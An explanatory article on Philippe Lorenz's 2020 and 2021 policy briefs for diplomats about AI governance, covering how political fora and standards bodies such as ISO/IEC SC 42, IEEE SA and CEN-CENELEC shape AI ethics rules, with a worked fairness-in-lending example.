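# Philippe Lorenz's 2020 paper on AI governance through political fora and standards bodies

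## Why a Berlin think tank mapped AI governance for diplomats, 2018 to 2020

*AI Governance through Political Fora and Standards Developing Organizations* is a policy brief by Philippe Lorenz, a technology policy researcher. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) published it on 15 September 2020. He wrote it for diplomats and other foreign ministry officials. His main claim is that they cannot shape the rules on artificial intelligence (AI) through diplomatic meetings alone, because the bodies that set technical standards are working on AI ethics too.

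A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, methods or vocabulary for a product or process. Companies normally follow it by choice, unless a law or contract relies on it. Standards developing organisations (SDOs) are the bodies whose members write and approve these documents. Lorenz considers them alongside what he calls political fora, such as the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where governments negotiate principles or rules.

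### The think tank and the Foreign Office

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) was legally an association without an endowment, although *Stiftung* is German for foundation. It said it used the word to underline its non-profit character. It was small, with a budget of 1.2 million euros in 2016. Charitable foundations were its largest group of donors, and it also took money from public bodies and companies. In 2024 it renamed itself interface, partly because the new name was easier for people outside Germany to pronounce. It is still based in Berlin.

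The 2020 paper came out of Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy, a Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) project supported by the German Federal Foreign Office and the Mercator Foundation, a private German foundation. SNV thought that diplomats lacked the knowledge to take part usefully in the AI debate, and it wanted to help them build that knowledge and set an agenda. The project page lists four problems for German and European foreign policy: dependence on other countries for data, hardware, software and skilled people; the threat that AI systems pose to human rights; the need for embassies to report on AI developments abroad; and the need for ministries to understand the political and technical bodies that were starting to govern the technology. The 2020 paper addresses the last of these.

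The Foreign Office was therefore both a funder and an intended reader of the work. In *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* (2021), the follow-up to the 2020 paper, Lorenz thanked an official in the ministry's policy planning unit for three years of insight into how the ministry makes policy. The project's papers carry a notice that their views are not necessarily those of the funders, but the ministry's involvement probably helps explain why they dwell on what a ministry can do with its existing staff and budget. That involvement also makes the ministry's interest in the project weak evidence that anyone there acted on the advice.

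### What the 2018 paper asked of foreign ministries

The project began with a workshop that SNV held in Berlin in September 2017 with the Foreign Office and the Mercator Foundation. Of the 21 listed participants, four came from the Foreign Office and none came from a standards body. Others worked at the AI Now Institute in New York, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the engineering company Bosch and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

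In January 2018 three SNV staff turned the discussion into a paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* (Scott, Heumann and Lorenz 2018). It started from the way diplomats had handled the internet, which Ben Scott had seen as an adviser at the US State Department from 2010 to 2012. When Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, made internet freedom a priority in January 2010, many foreign policy experts considered it a distraction, and very few foreign ministries employed technology experts. Ministries hurried to catch up after WikiLeaks, the Arab Spring and the Snowden revelations, and Scott and colleagues wanted them to start earlier with AI.

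Most of their advice was about organisation. They argued that AI would affect economic, security and human rights work, so each department would need people who understood it, and a small AI office or a special envoy would not be enough. Ministries would have to recruit some of those people from outside the usual diplomatic career, and give up other work to make room. They should also try out policies on a small scale and revise them as the technology changed, much as software companies do.

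Scott and colleagues applied the familiar instruments of embassy reporting, talks with allies, public diplomacy, grants and work through treaty organisations to economic disruption, autonomous weapons, and democracy and ethics. They asked ministries to work out which countries automation might destabilise, since mass unemployment could lead to migration or unrest. On weapons, they said governments should state which uses of AI they would not accept and adapt arms control to software that might look entirely civilian. On democracy, they wanted ministries to fund research organisations that could audit AI products coming onto world markets. Scott and colleagues admitted that ministries would eventually need deeper reform, but thought it futile to ask most of them for it in the short term.

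Despite this detail, the paper gave a diplomat little help in deciding which meetings to attend. Scott and colleagues wrote of "formal and informal groups of multilateral experts" and the lower levels of treaty organisations, and gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons as an example. They named no technical standards body. They used the word "standards" several times, but for rules on storing and exchanging data, common ways of measuring automation's effect on jobs, and trustworthy communication between states. The omission is understandable, since they presented the paper as an overview and a starting point, and other German advice of the time also focused on diplomacy. SWP's *The Need for International Regulation and Opportunities for German Foreign Policy* (2018), from a Berlin institute that advises the German government and parliament, urged Germany to use its influence in international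 forums to regulate the use of AI.

### From national strategies to a map

SNV's next papers addressed other gaps, starting with two in 2018 on national AI strategies, one of which outlined a strategy for Germany. In July 2019, Lorenz and Saslow (2019) explained machine learning to diplomats in *Demystifying AI and AI Companies*. They described its four inputs (data, software, hardware and human talent) and sorted AI companies into three stages, from young ventures to large platforms. Embassies could use the same scheme to report on the AI industry in their host countries. A memo on AI in Africa followed in July 2020.

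The paper closest to the later map is *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* (Saslow and Lorenz, 2019), published in September 2019. Saslow and Lorenz criticised governments and companies for producing lists of vague, unenforceable ethical principles. They argued that "fair" or "responsible" AI meant different things to different people, and that technology companies, mostly American or Chinese, had too much say in the definitions. They wanted governments to turn instead to human rights law, which already had agreed content and a record of changing what states do. A year later, Lorenz wrote about the organisations in which people were discussing AI ethics. The two papers are connected because a technical standard is another way to give a vague principle definite content, though it carries none of the legal force that Saslow and Lorenz had asked for.

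By then there was also more to map. According to *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, five standards development organisations had active groups on AI or were starting them in spring 2019. Governments were also taking an interest in standards. United Nations University reported that China's 2018 standards strategy gave priority to international work, and that a US executive order on AI gave similar priority to standards in general. A foreign ministry that followed only the UN and the OECD would have missed these developments.

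Lorenz came to the subject from domestic policy. When the 2018 paper appeared, he was managing an SNV project on the German labour market, where he studied how automation was changing occupations. He had also worked on digital technology in Germany's energy transition. By January 2019, when he spoke at an event of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, he was leading the foreign policy project, according to ITIF's *Philippe Lorenz*. He has since left SNV. In September 2023 the OECD, one of the political forums he had mapped, published *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* by Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill (2023). The paper sets out the risks that governments would have to deal with, including disinformation, copyright disputes and shifts in labour markets.

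### How a technical standard is made

The 2020 paper's argument depends on who gets to write a standard, which varies between standards bodies. Two of the most important are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and the IEC's members are national committees.

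Work usually begins when a national committee proposes a new standard. The other countries on the relevant technical committee vote on whether to take it up, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to send experts. These experts form a working group and write the drafts. Lorenz notes that an expert's personal standing can matter more at this stage than the organisation behind them. National committees comment on the drafts, and the group revises the text until it reaches consensus, which in ISO and IEC requires only that no important party still firmly opposes a substantial point. Each national committee then casts one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the countries participating in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process normally takes about three years from proposal to publication.

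Each national committee follows this work through domestic "mirror committees", and Lorenz writes that most national committees now spend most of their time on this. A mirror committee brings together companies, academics and sometimes officials or civil society groups from the country. They agree on the country's comments and vote, and choose the experts to send. A German ministry that wants to change an ISO draft has no vote of its own, so it has to persuade a committee at DIN. Specialists from companies do most of the work in such committees.

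ISO and IEC run their AI work together in a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which they set up in 2017. Ethics was on its agenda from the start, because the governing boards of ISO and IEC approved the committee on the understanding that it would deal with "societal concerns". By 2020 it had six working groups, one of them shared with another committee. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2022) describes ethics as something to consider across the whole programme, with one new project devoted to it. Another part of the programme covers trustworthiness, including bias, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. The ethics project, however, was to produce a technical report, a type of document that gives information but sets no requirements for companies to comply with.

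Countries have no votes in the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which belongs to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association based in the United States. Its members are individuals and organisations, mostly companies. In some projects each person in the voting group has one vote, and in others each organisation does. A text needs the approval of 75 per cent of those who vote for or against it. Members do not go through national committees, so a government cannot instruct a delegation, and a company with staff in ten countries does not need to win over ten mirror committees.

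IEEE SA also went further into ethics than most. It first published two volumes on the principles of AI ethics, then began turning them into standards, the 7000 series. Lorenz lists projects on ethical concerns during system design, transparency, algorithmic bias and systems that fail safely. One document in the series, on assessing how AI affects human well-being, was already out in 2020. It was published as a recommended practice, which gives advice rather than the requirements of a full standard.

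Europe has its own standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, which consist of national committees, as ISO and IEC do. Lorenz writes that each country has one vote there too. That is true for many decisions, but larger countries' votes have more weight when members vote on a finished European standard. In September 2020 CEN and CENELEC had no standing committee on AI, only a focus group, set up in December 2018, that was drawing up a roadmap. Their joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (JTC 21), started work on 1 June 2021, according to the European Commission's *Policy and legislation* page. It now writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

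### When countries have to adopt a standard

Lorenz overstates the force of international standards when he writes in the 2021 brief that they replace competing national ones and that all member states adopt them. A country's standards body may adopt an ISO or IEC standard as a national standard, change it or ignore it, even if the country voted for it. The obligation he describes exists in CEN and CENELEC, whose national committees must publish every approved European standard as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

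Under long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one. If they adopt a standard from SC 42, the German, French and Polish national committees must add it to their catalogues, even though they were free to ignore the international version. A company in Germany may still build its product another way, unless a law or a customer demands the standard.

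Voluntary standards can still spread widely. United Nations University points to ISO's environmental standards, which hundreds of thousands of companies in more than 170 countries have implemented at considerable expense. Trade law also adds some pressure. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A foreign ministry that ignored SC 42 could therefore have to deal with the committee's standards later, in a trade dispute or a draft law.

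## What the 2020 paper maps and argues, and how it was received

The 2020 paper is subtitled *Mapping the actors relevant to AI governance*, and its published summary outlines the map and the argument. In it, Lorenz names the UN, the OECD and the European Commission among political fora, and ISO, IEC and IEEE SA among SDOs. The paper evidently covers more than these six, since Lorenz refers readers back to it in the 2021 brief for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and for diplomats' work in the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 15 founding members launched in June 2020.

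Lorenz also wanted to show diplomats how political fora and standards bodies are connected. One connection is liaison status, for which the 2021 brief again cites the earlier paper. An outside organisation with this status at an ISO or IEC committee can see the committee's documents, attend its meetings and nominate experts to its working groups. Category A liaisons can also comment and propose new work, but they cannot vote. The European Commission is a liaison to SC 42, so at least one political body on the map can take part in the standards work.

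### Four contrasts

The two kinds of body have the same themes, Lorenz writes, but different stakeholders, goals, outputs and reach.

States negotiate in political fora, while SDOs mostly serve the private sector, though in AI this mostly did not include the best-known laboratories. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that among leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft had joined the US committee that follows SC 42, and none had joined the British one. Few of these organisations' staff had volunteered for IEEE SA's 7000 series on ethics either, although the evidence for this was thin, consisting of observations of one working group and an interview with the chair of another.

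Political fora and SDOs also have different goals. In political fora, governments try to agree on ethical principles and sometimes pursue binding rules. People in SDOs usually work on terminology and technical benchmarks, so that products work together and companies can sell them in more markets. Work on ethics was a departure from this, and IEEE itself called its AI series "unique" among its standards because earlier ones had focused on interoperability, safety and trade.

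Lorenz contrasts the "non-binding, soft AI principles" that states often produce with the industry standards that SDOs adopt by consensus. Standards are normally voluntary too, but they differ from principles in practice because an engineer can follow a standard clause by clause and an auditor can sometimes check the result. The European Commission also fits awkwardly among the political fora because it can propose binding law, as it did for AI in April 2021, seven months after the paper came out.

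The reach of political fora and standards bodies is harder to compare. The OECD has a limited membership, but in June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. ISO and IEC have most of the world's countries as members, and their standards can also spread from company to company. Cihon cites an ISO and IEC standard on information security, which had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017. However, that standard is mature and has an obvious commercial use, and no AI ethics standard had been adopted nearly as widely by 2020.

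### From scarce resources to two sets of meetings

Foreign ministries have limited time and money, so they have to choose which AI initiatives to follow. Lorenz argues that they must follow both diplomatic talks and the work of standards bodies, though their diplomats will be tempted to focus only on the talks. Much of what states agree there is non-binding, and he considers the talks "useless" unless they lead to concrete policies. Meanwhile, ISO, IEC and IEEE SA are pursuing industry standards on the same ethical questions, and these standards will probably affect what diplomats later negotiate.

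The end of this argument is in some tension with its start, because it gives a ministry that is short of staff more meetings to follow. Lorenz's answer is that the map helps diplomats choose among them. A diplomat who knows who takes part in an initiative, and what they want from it, can decide whether it fits the ministry's goals and deserves attention. This is sensible but incomplete, because a ministry also needs to know which bodies are likely to have an effect and where a government can influence the result.

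Cihon does rank the two main venues, putting SC 42 ahead of IEEE SA. Governments already refer to ISO standards in regulation, but he found no regulation that required an IEEE standard. ISO also had experience with standards that third parties enforce, and states have more influence there. He was advising AI researchers on where to spend their time, but his reasons apply at least as well to a foreign ministry.

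Lorenz sees two obstacles for diplomats who want to take part in standards bodies. Some bodies cater only to the private sector and do not let policy makers join. In others, participants need technical expertise and industry knowledge that diplomats may not have.

The first obstacle seems less serious than the lack of expertise, which a change in membership rules would not remove. Anyone interested could join a working group in IEEE SA's 7000 series by contacting it, according to Cihon, and the US committee that follows SC 42 was open to any American whom its standards materially affected. IEEE SA did restrict its ethics certification programme to organisations with an advanced corporate membership. In the 2021 brief, Lorenz himself says that national committees allow public officials to join their working groups but have trouble attracting them, partly because people think of the work as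 highly technical.

The 2020 summary makes modest recommendations, all forms of the reporting that embassies already do. It advises diplomats to get an overview of the bodies and main actors, then judge which initiatives match their country's foreign policy goals. It also advises them to watch for shifts in industry that could matter for economic rivalry between states, and to report what they learn to their capital, because AI policy is both a domestic and a foreign matter. Lorenz does not ask ministries to send people to draft standards, a step he took up the following year.

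### Do standards on ethics affect governments?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because standards bodies are working on ethics, their work will affect negotiations between governments. A committee can discuss fairness for years and produce a document that companies and ministers ignore. Lorenz says only that consequences are likely, while Cihon explains in more detail how they could come about.

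He begins with why companies follow standards. With what he calls network standards, such as the one for Wi-Fi, each company gains by doing the same as the others, so nobody has to enforce the standard. Other standards, such as those on pollution, require a company to bear a cost for the benefit of outsiders. Someone has to enforce these, because a company can do better by ignoring the standard while its competitors comply. Cihon classed IEEE's project on algorithmic bias as a network standard, apparently because he expected companies to adopt good practice voluntarily. That seems optimistic, since a lender that would lose money by correcting a bias has a reason not to look for it.

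Governments can press companies to comply with a standard by writing it into regulation or demanding it from their suppliers. At the US Department of Defense, for instance, project managers can cite a software standard in a request for proposals, put it in the contract and then judge the supplier's work against it. Large companies make similar demands on their contractors. Some firms also adopt standards because doing so may protect them in lawsuits or lower their insurance premiums.

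The World Trade Organization rules on international standards help less than they first appear to. They do not oblige a government to regulate anything. Cihon adds that scholars disagree about whether the rules cover digital goods with no physical form, which would include much AI software. Formal disputes are also rare. He counts six for 2015, against some 25,000 notices of national measures.

In each of these cases, a standard gains force because a government, a large customer or an insurer insists on it. The existence of an ethics standard is therefore weak evidence that anyone will have to comply with it. A foreign ministry may learn more about a standard's prospects from its own procurement office or the economics ministry than from the committee that wrote it. EU legislators have since given certain European standards a legal role through the AI Act.

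Standards could also affect negotiations without binding anyone, by giving negotiators shared definitions and methods of measurement. Cihon points out that states have often started with limited agreements of this kind and built on them, as when the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol. He suggests that IEEE's work on measuring the transparency of AI systems could one day help states monitor an agreement on advanced AI. This was speculation, since no such agreement existed. But it is closer to what Lorenz predicts than the idea of standards as a hidden form of law, and it gives diplomats a reason to pay attention while the definitions are still in draft.

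In September 2020, Lorenz had good reason to tell diplomats to watch these committees, but much less reason to expect any particular document to constrain them. The one ethics document IEEE SA had finished set no requirements, and the one SC 42 was planning would not either.

### An illustration: fairness in lending

An example that is not from Lorenz's paper makes the difference between a principle and a standard easier to see. Suppose a bank is developing software to decide who gets a loan.

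Under the AI principles that OECD governments adopted in May 2019, people who build or run AI systems should respect fairness, non-discrimination and equality throughout a system's life, with safeguards that suit the context. The bank's developers can learn from these principles that fairness matters, but not what to measure, how large a difference between groups is acceptable, or who should check their work.

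IEEE 7003 is about how developers deal with bias. Lorenz lists it as a draft in the 2021 brief, and IEEE SA has since completed it. Following it, the bank's team would set criteria for choosing the data on which it tests the software for bias. It would record the limits within which it has tested the system, so that a branch in another country does not use the system on a population the team never considered. It would also help loan officers avoid misreading the results. Even if the team did all of this carefully, it would still have to decide for itself how much bias is too much.

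ISO/IEC TR 24027, on the same subject, is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It describes where bias comes from and how to measure it, from data collection to everyday use. It offers several measures of fairness, which can conflict.

Say 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. In group A 80 would repay, and in group B 40 would. If the software predicts this perfectly, the bank lends to exactly those 120 people. Every applicant who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to, which satisfies a measure called equality of opportunity. But the bank has approved 80 per cent of group A and only 40 per cent of group B, so it fails demographic parity, which compares overall approval rates.

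The bank could instead meet the second measure, equal approval rates, by approving 60 people from each group. But it would then turn away 20 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 20 people in group B who will not. Among applicants who would repay, 75 per cent in group A and 100 per cent in group B would get a loan, so the bank would no longer meet the first measure.

The technical report gives developers terms to describe this choice, but somebody else has to make it. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that this limit is general. They say technical standards cannot certify that a system complies with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to determine them. They still think standards can help encourage good practice.

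The example supports part of Lorenz's case. Experts in technical committees shape much of what "fairness" in the OECD text means in practice, because they decide which measures to include and what developers should document. Legislators and courts still have to decide the hardest question, which is what kind of unfairness a society will accept.

### How separate the two kinds of body are

Later research gives some support to Lorenz's division between political fora and standards bodies. Nora von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that technical experts from rival countries cooperate in standards bodies, while their governments cooperate less on AI ethics. If the two kinds of body formed a single system, the rivalry should look similar in both. Her finding also suggests that foreign ministries could bring their disputes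 into standards work if they become more involved in it, a risk missing from the 2020 summary.

Cihon supports the division less clearly. He treats standards bodies as a distinct kind of institution, in which technical experts have more say than in most diplomatic settings. He notes that UN groups of governmental experts can only give advice, whereas experts in an SDO help write rules that companies may follow around the world. But states have greater influence in ISO and IEC, so the three SDOs Lorenz names are not private-sector bodies to the same degree.

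Governments also had a large economic interest in these bodies. Cihon describes how the United States blocked a foreign takeover of the chip company Qualcomm because it feared that China could then gain influence over 5G standards. He cites an estimate that Qualcomm held about 15 per cent of 5G patents and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. He also writes that the American machine tool industry did not try to shape international standards and then declined, while its German and Italian competitors did try and stayed strong. The comparison does not establish that standards caused these outcomes, but it would have interested a German ministry. When Cihon wrote, he thought AI standards were much less political than telecommunications standards, but he expected that to change.

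Much on the political side depended on the OECD, which a plain list of fora would not have shown. The G20 had drawn on the OECD's principles, and GPAI's members had committed themselves to those principles and based their secretariat at the OECD. A small foreign ministry could therefore reasonably have started with the OECD.

The OECD also shows how much political fora and standards bodies overlap. Its *Overview and agenda* for a meeting of its AI expert network lists members from technical and standards development organisations, as well as officials, academics, companies, trade unions and civil society. The OECD's recommendation on AI calls on governments to foster global technical standards for trustworthy AI, according to a summary by the events and training company Informa Connect. Diplomats who worked on that text had therefore already endorsed standards as a way to carry out their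 principles. This overlap makes Lorenz's distinction between the two less clear, but it strengthens his advice to follow both.

### Reception

The paper attracted little public attention. The Living Library, an online digest of work on governance, reposted Lorenz's summary without comment. The AI Standards Hub's British online collection on AI standards includes the same summary, in an entry titled *AI governance through political fora and standards developing organisations*. The entry is dated 8 September 2024, almost four years after the paper, so the date probably refers to the listing. Both sites helped people find the paper, but the listings are not evidence that anyone acted on it.

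The researchers Goebel, Bons and Buchkremer cite the paper in passing. No known study tests its map or builds on it in depth. There is also no public sign that a foreign ministry changed its practice because of the paper, though officials can use a briefing without citing it. The clearest use of the paper is by Lorenz himself, who calls it the "precursor" to his 2021 brief and recommends reading the two together.

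## The 2021 follow-up: how foreign ministries could take part in standard-setting

In his 2020 paper, Lorenz advised diplomats to watch the standards bodies. In the 2021 brief, which SNV published on 25 August 2021, he told European foreign ministries how they could take part in standard-setting. The Federal Foreign Office and the Mercator Foundation funded the project behind both papers.

His colleague Kate Saslow interviewed experts on AI standards for the brief, and SNV held an online workshop with such experts in February 2021. Several people commented on the text, including Olia Kanevskaia, a scholar who studies the rules of standards bodies. Lorenz credits the interviews with some of his key insights but does not cite them individually, so readers cannot tell how many people hold the views he attributes to standards experts. This matters most where he describes what those experts will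 not tolerate from politicians.

### Human rights and the balance of power

Lorenz gives diplomats two reasons to care about technical standards. One is human rights, which foreign ministries in democracies promote and which AI surveillance can violate. He notes that police, border guards and armed forces in democracies use such systems too. Harm is especially likely when they use a system in a setting its developers didn't have in mind. For instance, face recognition software may fail if the people it scans differ in skin colour from those in the training data, or if the cameras are worse.

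Standards matter here because they turn principles such as transparency into product features. Companies export those features with their products, and Lorenz thinks this could help protect people's rights abroad. This works better for some rights than for others. A standard that makes face recognition equally accurate for everyone reduces wrongful arrests, but it also gives governments a better tool for tracking dissidents.

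The other reason is the balance of power. American companies design the most advanced AI chips and run the largest cloud services, and Lorenz worries that European car and machinery makers will come to depend on foreign AI. States have noticed that standards can help their industries. He lists China, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and the EU as having published strategies for AI standards. He counts generously, since his evidence for the United Kingdom includes a review by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which deals with the conduct of public officials.

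His claims about China are better supported. China has exported its own standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its infrastructure programme abroad. He also points to the growing number of Chinese chairs and secretariats in standards bodies. According to Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, the number of ISO and IEC committee secretariats held by China had risen by nearly 70 per cent in a decade. But the number fell from 88 to 75 between 2019 and the end of 2020, so the trend was less steady than Lorenz implies. These figures also cover all ISO and IEC fields, not only AI.

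### Four strategies compared

In an annex, Lorenz compares American, Chinese, EU and German plans for AI standards. He adds a second, more political document to each of the American and Chinese entries. The American one is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body.

| | Documents | Promotion abroad | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
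| United States | Federal plan for AI standards (2019); NSCAI final report (2021) | Strong | Defence and technological leadership |
| China | White paper on AI standards (2018); Communist Party proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan (2020) | Strong | Economic growth and leadership |
| EU | CEN and CENELEC road map (2020) | Medium | Trustworthy AI, EU values, the single market |
| Germany | Road map by DIN and its electrotechnical partner DKE (2020) | Weak | Trustworthy AI, sovereignty, data protection |

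The American plan asked federal agencies to champion US priorities wherever AI standards were being developed. The Chinese white paper described international work on AI standards as still in its infancy and urged the Chinese government to take advantage of this. CEN and CENELEC were more reserved. They preferred international standards and wanted Europe to write its own only where none existed or where existing ones did not support EU law. The German document warned that China and the United States might pursue interests at odds with EU values, but it concentrated on making systems work together and on managing and protecting data.

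Lorenz does not explain how he chose between "strong", "medium" and "weak". His choice of documents probably widened the gap between the American and European ratings. Some of the most assertive American items, such as a coalition of democracies to defend the integrity of standards, come from NSCAI, which advised on national security. The European and German road maps came from standards bodies, which had less reason to write about foreign policy. Adding an EU trade or security strategy would have made the comparison fairer. The ratings are still useful as a description of what European standards bodies were thinking about in 2020, and they support Lorenz's complaint that foreign policy was missing from that thinking.

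### Why diplomats were absent

Foreign ministries are absent from standard-setting mainly for administrative reasons. Governments can use standards to lower trade barriers or misuse them to raise new ones, so economics ministries have traditionally handled the subject. Lorenz again mentions diplomats' lack of technical expertise. Few foreign ministries treated technology as a priority, and he found that nobody in them was clearly responsible for it.

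Lorenz thinks the old division of labour no longer makes sense, because AI standards affect both trade and human rights. He also thinks diplomats can contribute their skill at settling conflicts between people who want different things, which is largely what standards work consists of.

### Passive and active options

Lorenz sorts his advice into passive and active options. He expects funding to be limited, so he suggests that ministries start with standards on AI ethics and add cybersecurity and trade later.

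Reporting, which Lorenz had already recommended in 2020, is the passive option that requires the fewest resources. Embassies could collect evidence of how other states position themselves in AI standards, starting with the national committees, which know what foreign governments and companies consider important. Diplomats could also ask companies about tensions in the working groups, or pay market observers for technical analysis. Governments already received reports on standards, but mostly from an industrial policy perspective.

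Lorenz also counts grants for civil society groups as passive. Working groups meet throughout the year and around the world, which favours large companies. He cites an estimate by Melanie Hart, published in the *Washington Post*, that it costs about $300,000 a year for one engineer to work on proposals and attend the meetings. A foreign ministry could pay for human rights organisations to follow a standard from start to finish. This is passive only for the ministry, since the recipients would help write the text. These grants may be the most effective of his proposals, because they bring people with relevant expertise into the working groups without requiring the ministry to train its own.

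Active engagement also starts with the national committee, which gives access to international projects. Lorenz advises foreign ministries to add a foreign policy view to their country's standards strategy, so that it covers human rights as well as exports. He also advises them to cooperate with other ministries. His precedent is export control, where foreign and economics ministries already decide together which civilian technologies could have military uses. They could judge in the same way which AI standards endanger human rights, and raise objections even when these would cost companies business. An obvious place for Germany to begin was the joint commission on standards that its economics ministry had agreed with China in 2011 to set up. Lorenz thought experienced diplomats should assist such work.

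Finally, Lorenz wants governments to cooperate with allies, which some were already doing. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) mentions a G7 framework for collaboration on digital technical standards and an EU-US working group. Lorenz warns that companies do not want such agreements to dictate the content of standards. He suggests that allies can do more by coordinating their laws on AI, which then guide the engineers.

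Most of this "active" programme takes place in government offices. Only work in the committees would require diplomats who can follow a discussion about, for example, the robustness of neural networks. To prepare for that work, Lorenz repeats the 2018 paper's call to recruit from outside the diplomatic service. He adds that ministries should teach more technology in diplomatic academies and give senior diplomats clear responsibility for the subject.

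### An interagency group on the American model

Lorenz also wants foreign ministries to press for a permanent cross-ministry group on AI standards. His model is a team that NSCAI had proposed to support the AI standards coordinator at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, NIST would supply five full-time staff, and the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the US Agency for International Development would supply one each. The budget was $3.3 million a year, including travel, or $300,000 for each of the 11 people, the same as Hart's estimate for an engineer. NSCAI also proposed $5 million in grants to help scholars and researchers take part in international work on data and technical standards, and $1 million for smaller companies.

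These sums are small for a large European government, so cost alone does not explain why ministries had nothing similar. But the American team had only been recommended to Congress, and Lorenz had no results to show. He also cites NSCAI's report as evidence that the United States already coordinated its technology policy across the whole government. Yet in the report's chapter on international policy, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the commissioners complained that the State Department had no clear lead on emerging technology and that allies did not know which official to contact, which was much the same problem European diplomats had.

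### The limits Lorenz concedes

Lorenz expects diplomats to meet suspicion in the committees because engineers are there to solve a technical problem, while diplomats want to know what the solution will mean for policy, or to change it.

Standard-setting is also bottom-up. People in industry and universities identify a need and write a standard to meet it, whereas policy usually comes from the top. Lorenz therefore tells diplomats to join the existing process and work alongside the other participants. They will need patience, since a project can last for years and people who attend throughout have an advantage. Diplomats who change posts every few years would find this difficult.

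Standards experts also prefer one global standard to several regional ones. This is awkward for a European ministry that wants standards to reflect European values, because it may reach agreement more easily in CEN and CENELEC than in ISO, where China and the United States have a say.

Lorenz's most important concession is about political legitimacy. Companies dominate the committees, and many parts of society have little or no voice in them. He writes that adding more public officials would not solve this unless a constitutional body, such as a parliament, nominated them. He does not explain why a diplomat who answers to an elected minister would not be enough. Perhaps the reason is that no voter or legislator has asked that diplomat to settle questions of rights in a technical committee.

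Standards bodies therefore cannot fill gaps that politicians have left. Lorenz thinks this applies especially to AI, because states had not managed to agree on an international framework for regulating it. He also concedes that diplomats cannot stop companies from using standards for their main purposes, connecting products and opening markets.

### Bringing values in without taking over

Lorenz tells diplomats to be assertive and to guide standards work towards principles, but he warns them not to "over-legalize or over-politicize" the standards bodies or force their own goals on them. He wants diplomats to tell the people drafting an agreement about its political implications, yet he writes that geopolitical effects are not something to discuss while companies are trying to reach consensus.

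The two pieces of advice fit together if diplomats limit themselves to values that are already in law. Lorenz hints at this when he writes that the diplomats' aim is to ensure technical solutions meet a regulation's ethics requirements. Suppose a German official joins a DIN committee on testing face recognition. Because the law forbids discrimination, she could propose that developers report error rates separately by skin tone, and the engineers could discuss how to measure them. If she opposed a test method because a Chinese company had suggested it, they would have nothing technical to discuss.

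But this solution was only partly available in 2021. The AI Act was still a draft, and outside Europe there was often no agreed rule to cite. Diplomats would frequently have argued for goals that no legislature had approved, and Lorenz does not explain how to judge when they have gone too far.

### The case for keeping diplomats out

Critics of government involvement can start with the reason fierce competitors work together in standards bodies. Baron and Kanevskaia explain that participants are expected to pursue their own interests, but the organisation and its officers break the rules if they take sides. A company that loses an argument about a draft can still accept the result if it thinks the procedure was fair.

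*The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that voluntary consensus stops any single interest from imposing its priorities and produces better technical solutions than government mandates would. The White House's *US Gov National Standards Strategy* (2023) likewise describes well-functioning standards bodies as ones that choose ideas on technical merit, regardless of the proposer's nationality or employer.

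A government can grant export licences, buy products and close markets, so companies may defer to its representative even when the technical argument is weak. Once one government sends diplomats to defend its values, others have a reason to do the same, including governments whose values Lorenz wants to keep out. Engineers may then judge proposals by where they come from. In the worst case, rival blocs would write separate standards and products would stop working together, which would hurt an exporting country such as Germany.

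Some evidence supports this fear. In 2019, after the United States restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, IEEE and the mobile network standards partnership 3GPP issued statements on what the restrictions meant for participants. Both revoked or reversed their statements after members objected. Baron and Kanevskaia write that excluding companies departs from the principle of openness and risks splitting international standards. They add that some measures the United States considered against Chinese influence could themselves look like government interference.

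Business groups have made similar arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NIST Development of International Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2022) defends standards work led by the private sector. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Implementation of the United States Government National Standards Strategy* asks officials to identify specific cases of improper Chinese influence before acting against it. These groups represent companies that benefit from the current system. Their request for specific cases is still reasonable, and Lorenz cites none from AI committees.

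### Lorenz's reply

Lorenz answers that standard-setting is "highly political" even when no policy maker is present. Companies fight to get their own technology into a standard, and together their agreements can shift the balance of power. Participants know this but avoid discussing it openly.

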